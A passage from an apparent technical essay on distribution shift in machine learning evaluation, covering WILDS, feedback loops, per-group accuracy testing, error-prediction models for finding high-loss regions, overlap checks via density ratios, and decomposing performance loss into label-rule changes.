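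WILDS probably has less of this problem than WhyShift. Liu and colleagues argue that an image or a text usually contains most of what is needed to label it, and a pig looks like a pig at every camera. Two WILDS datasets, PovertyMap and Amazon, are likely exceptions. In PovertyMap, a satellite image shows only some signs of wealth, and the same kind of roof may go with different incomes in different countries. In Amazon, two users might write the same review but give different star ratings. In both cases, a model's score on WILDS would fall, but the score would not show why.

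### Feedback loops

WILDS also excludes feedback loops, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. Suppose 20% of the users of an auto-complete service write in a dialect that the model handles badly. If 60% of these users and 90% of the others stay after each update, the dialect group's share falls to 14% after one update and 10% after two. Each new model then has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from.

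A fixed test set can't show this, because its contents don't change in response to the model. Namkoong also uses the example of an auto-complete service, and reports that DRO kept the minority's share under control and made performance more uniform over time. In recommendation systems, the operator also sees how people respond only to the items that the system recommended. Testing for such effects takes repeated measurements after release, or a simulation of how users react.

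### Testing a model for these shifts

An evaluator can start by measuring accuracy on each named group, which requires labelled test data and a record of each example's group. The main risk is noise, because the lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 16 separate groups, with 100 test examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 73%. Scoring a fresh sample from the lowest-scoring group removes this bias, but it doesn't test for changes within a group. To test for those, the evaluator can adapt the approach of Jo and colleagues by ordering a group's examples by similarity, training without the examples at one end, and testing on them.

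The evaluator can next search for a bad region that nobody has named, using labelled data that the model has not trained on. The evaluator splits these data in two and uses one half to train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the input alone. In the other half, the evaluator selects, say, the 10% of examples with the highest predicted loss and measures the actual loss on them. Selecting by predicted loss avoids the problem in the four-cell example, where a subset made of the actual mistakes reflected only how many there were. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar model of the errors for finding risky regions when target data are scarce. If the second model is a shallow decision tree, people can read off what the region contains.

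The result is a lower limit on the loss in the worst region of that size. If the second model is weak, it picks examples almost at random, and the measured loss will be close to the average even if a region with much higher loss exists. If the evaluator measures the loss on the same half that trained the second model, the region will look worse than it is. With 2,000 examples in the second half, a region of 5% has only 100, so the standard error of its accuracy can reach 5 points. The method also can't find a region that is missing from the labelled data.

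The third check is whether the training data overlap with the data the model will be used on. It requires inputs from both but no labels. When the two samples are equally large, the classifier from the decomposition gives an estimate of the density ratio w, which is π(x) / (1 − π(x)). Inputs with π close to 1 have few or no counterparts in the training data. A useful summary is (Σw)² / Σw² over the training examples, which estimates how many equally weighted examples the reweighted ones are equivalent to. In the garden-camera example with 10% night photographs, 1,000 training photographs are equivalent to only 360.

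A powerful classifier can exaggerate the lack of overlap. If two hospitals save their images in different file formats, it may tell the hospitals apart perfectly from compression marks that don't affect the diagnosis, so their images would seem not to overlap at all. Using the model's own features instead of the raw images avoids some of this, but can also hide a real difference that the model ignores. DANN's features overlapped well on FMoW, but the model still failed.

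Finally, the evaluator can test for a changed label rule with the decomposition of Cai and colleagues. This is the only step that requires labelled target data, though it needs far less than training a new model would. The decomposition is reliable only where the inputs overlap, so the overlap check comes first. If the changed label rule accounts for a large part of the performance loss, the evaluator can repeat the decomposition with the label in place of the input. This shows how much of the loss comes from changes in class shares alone, which class weights might correct.

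A result near zero doesn't prove that the rule stayed the same, because the decomposition averages the change in the model's loss over all the shared inputs, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the model's error rises by 10 points on half of the shared inputs and falls by 10 points on the other half, the label-rule part is zero. Training separate models on the two datasets and mapping where they disagree, as Liu and colleagues did for California and Puerto Rico, can reveal such a change. This requires enough labelled target data to train the second model well.
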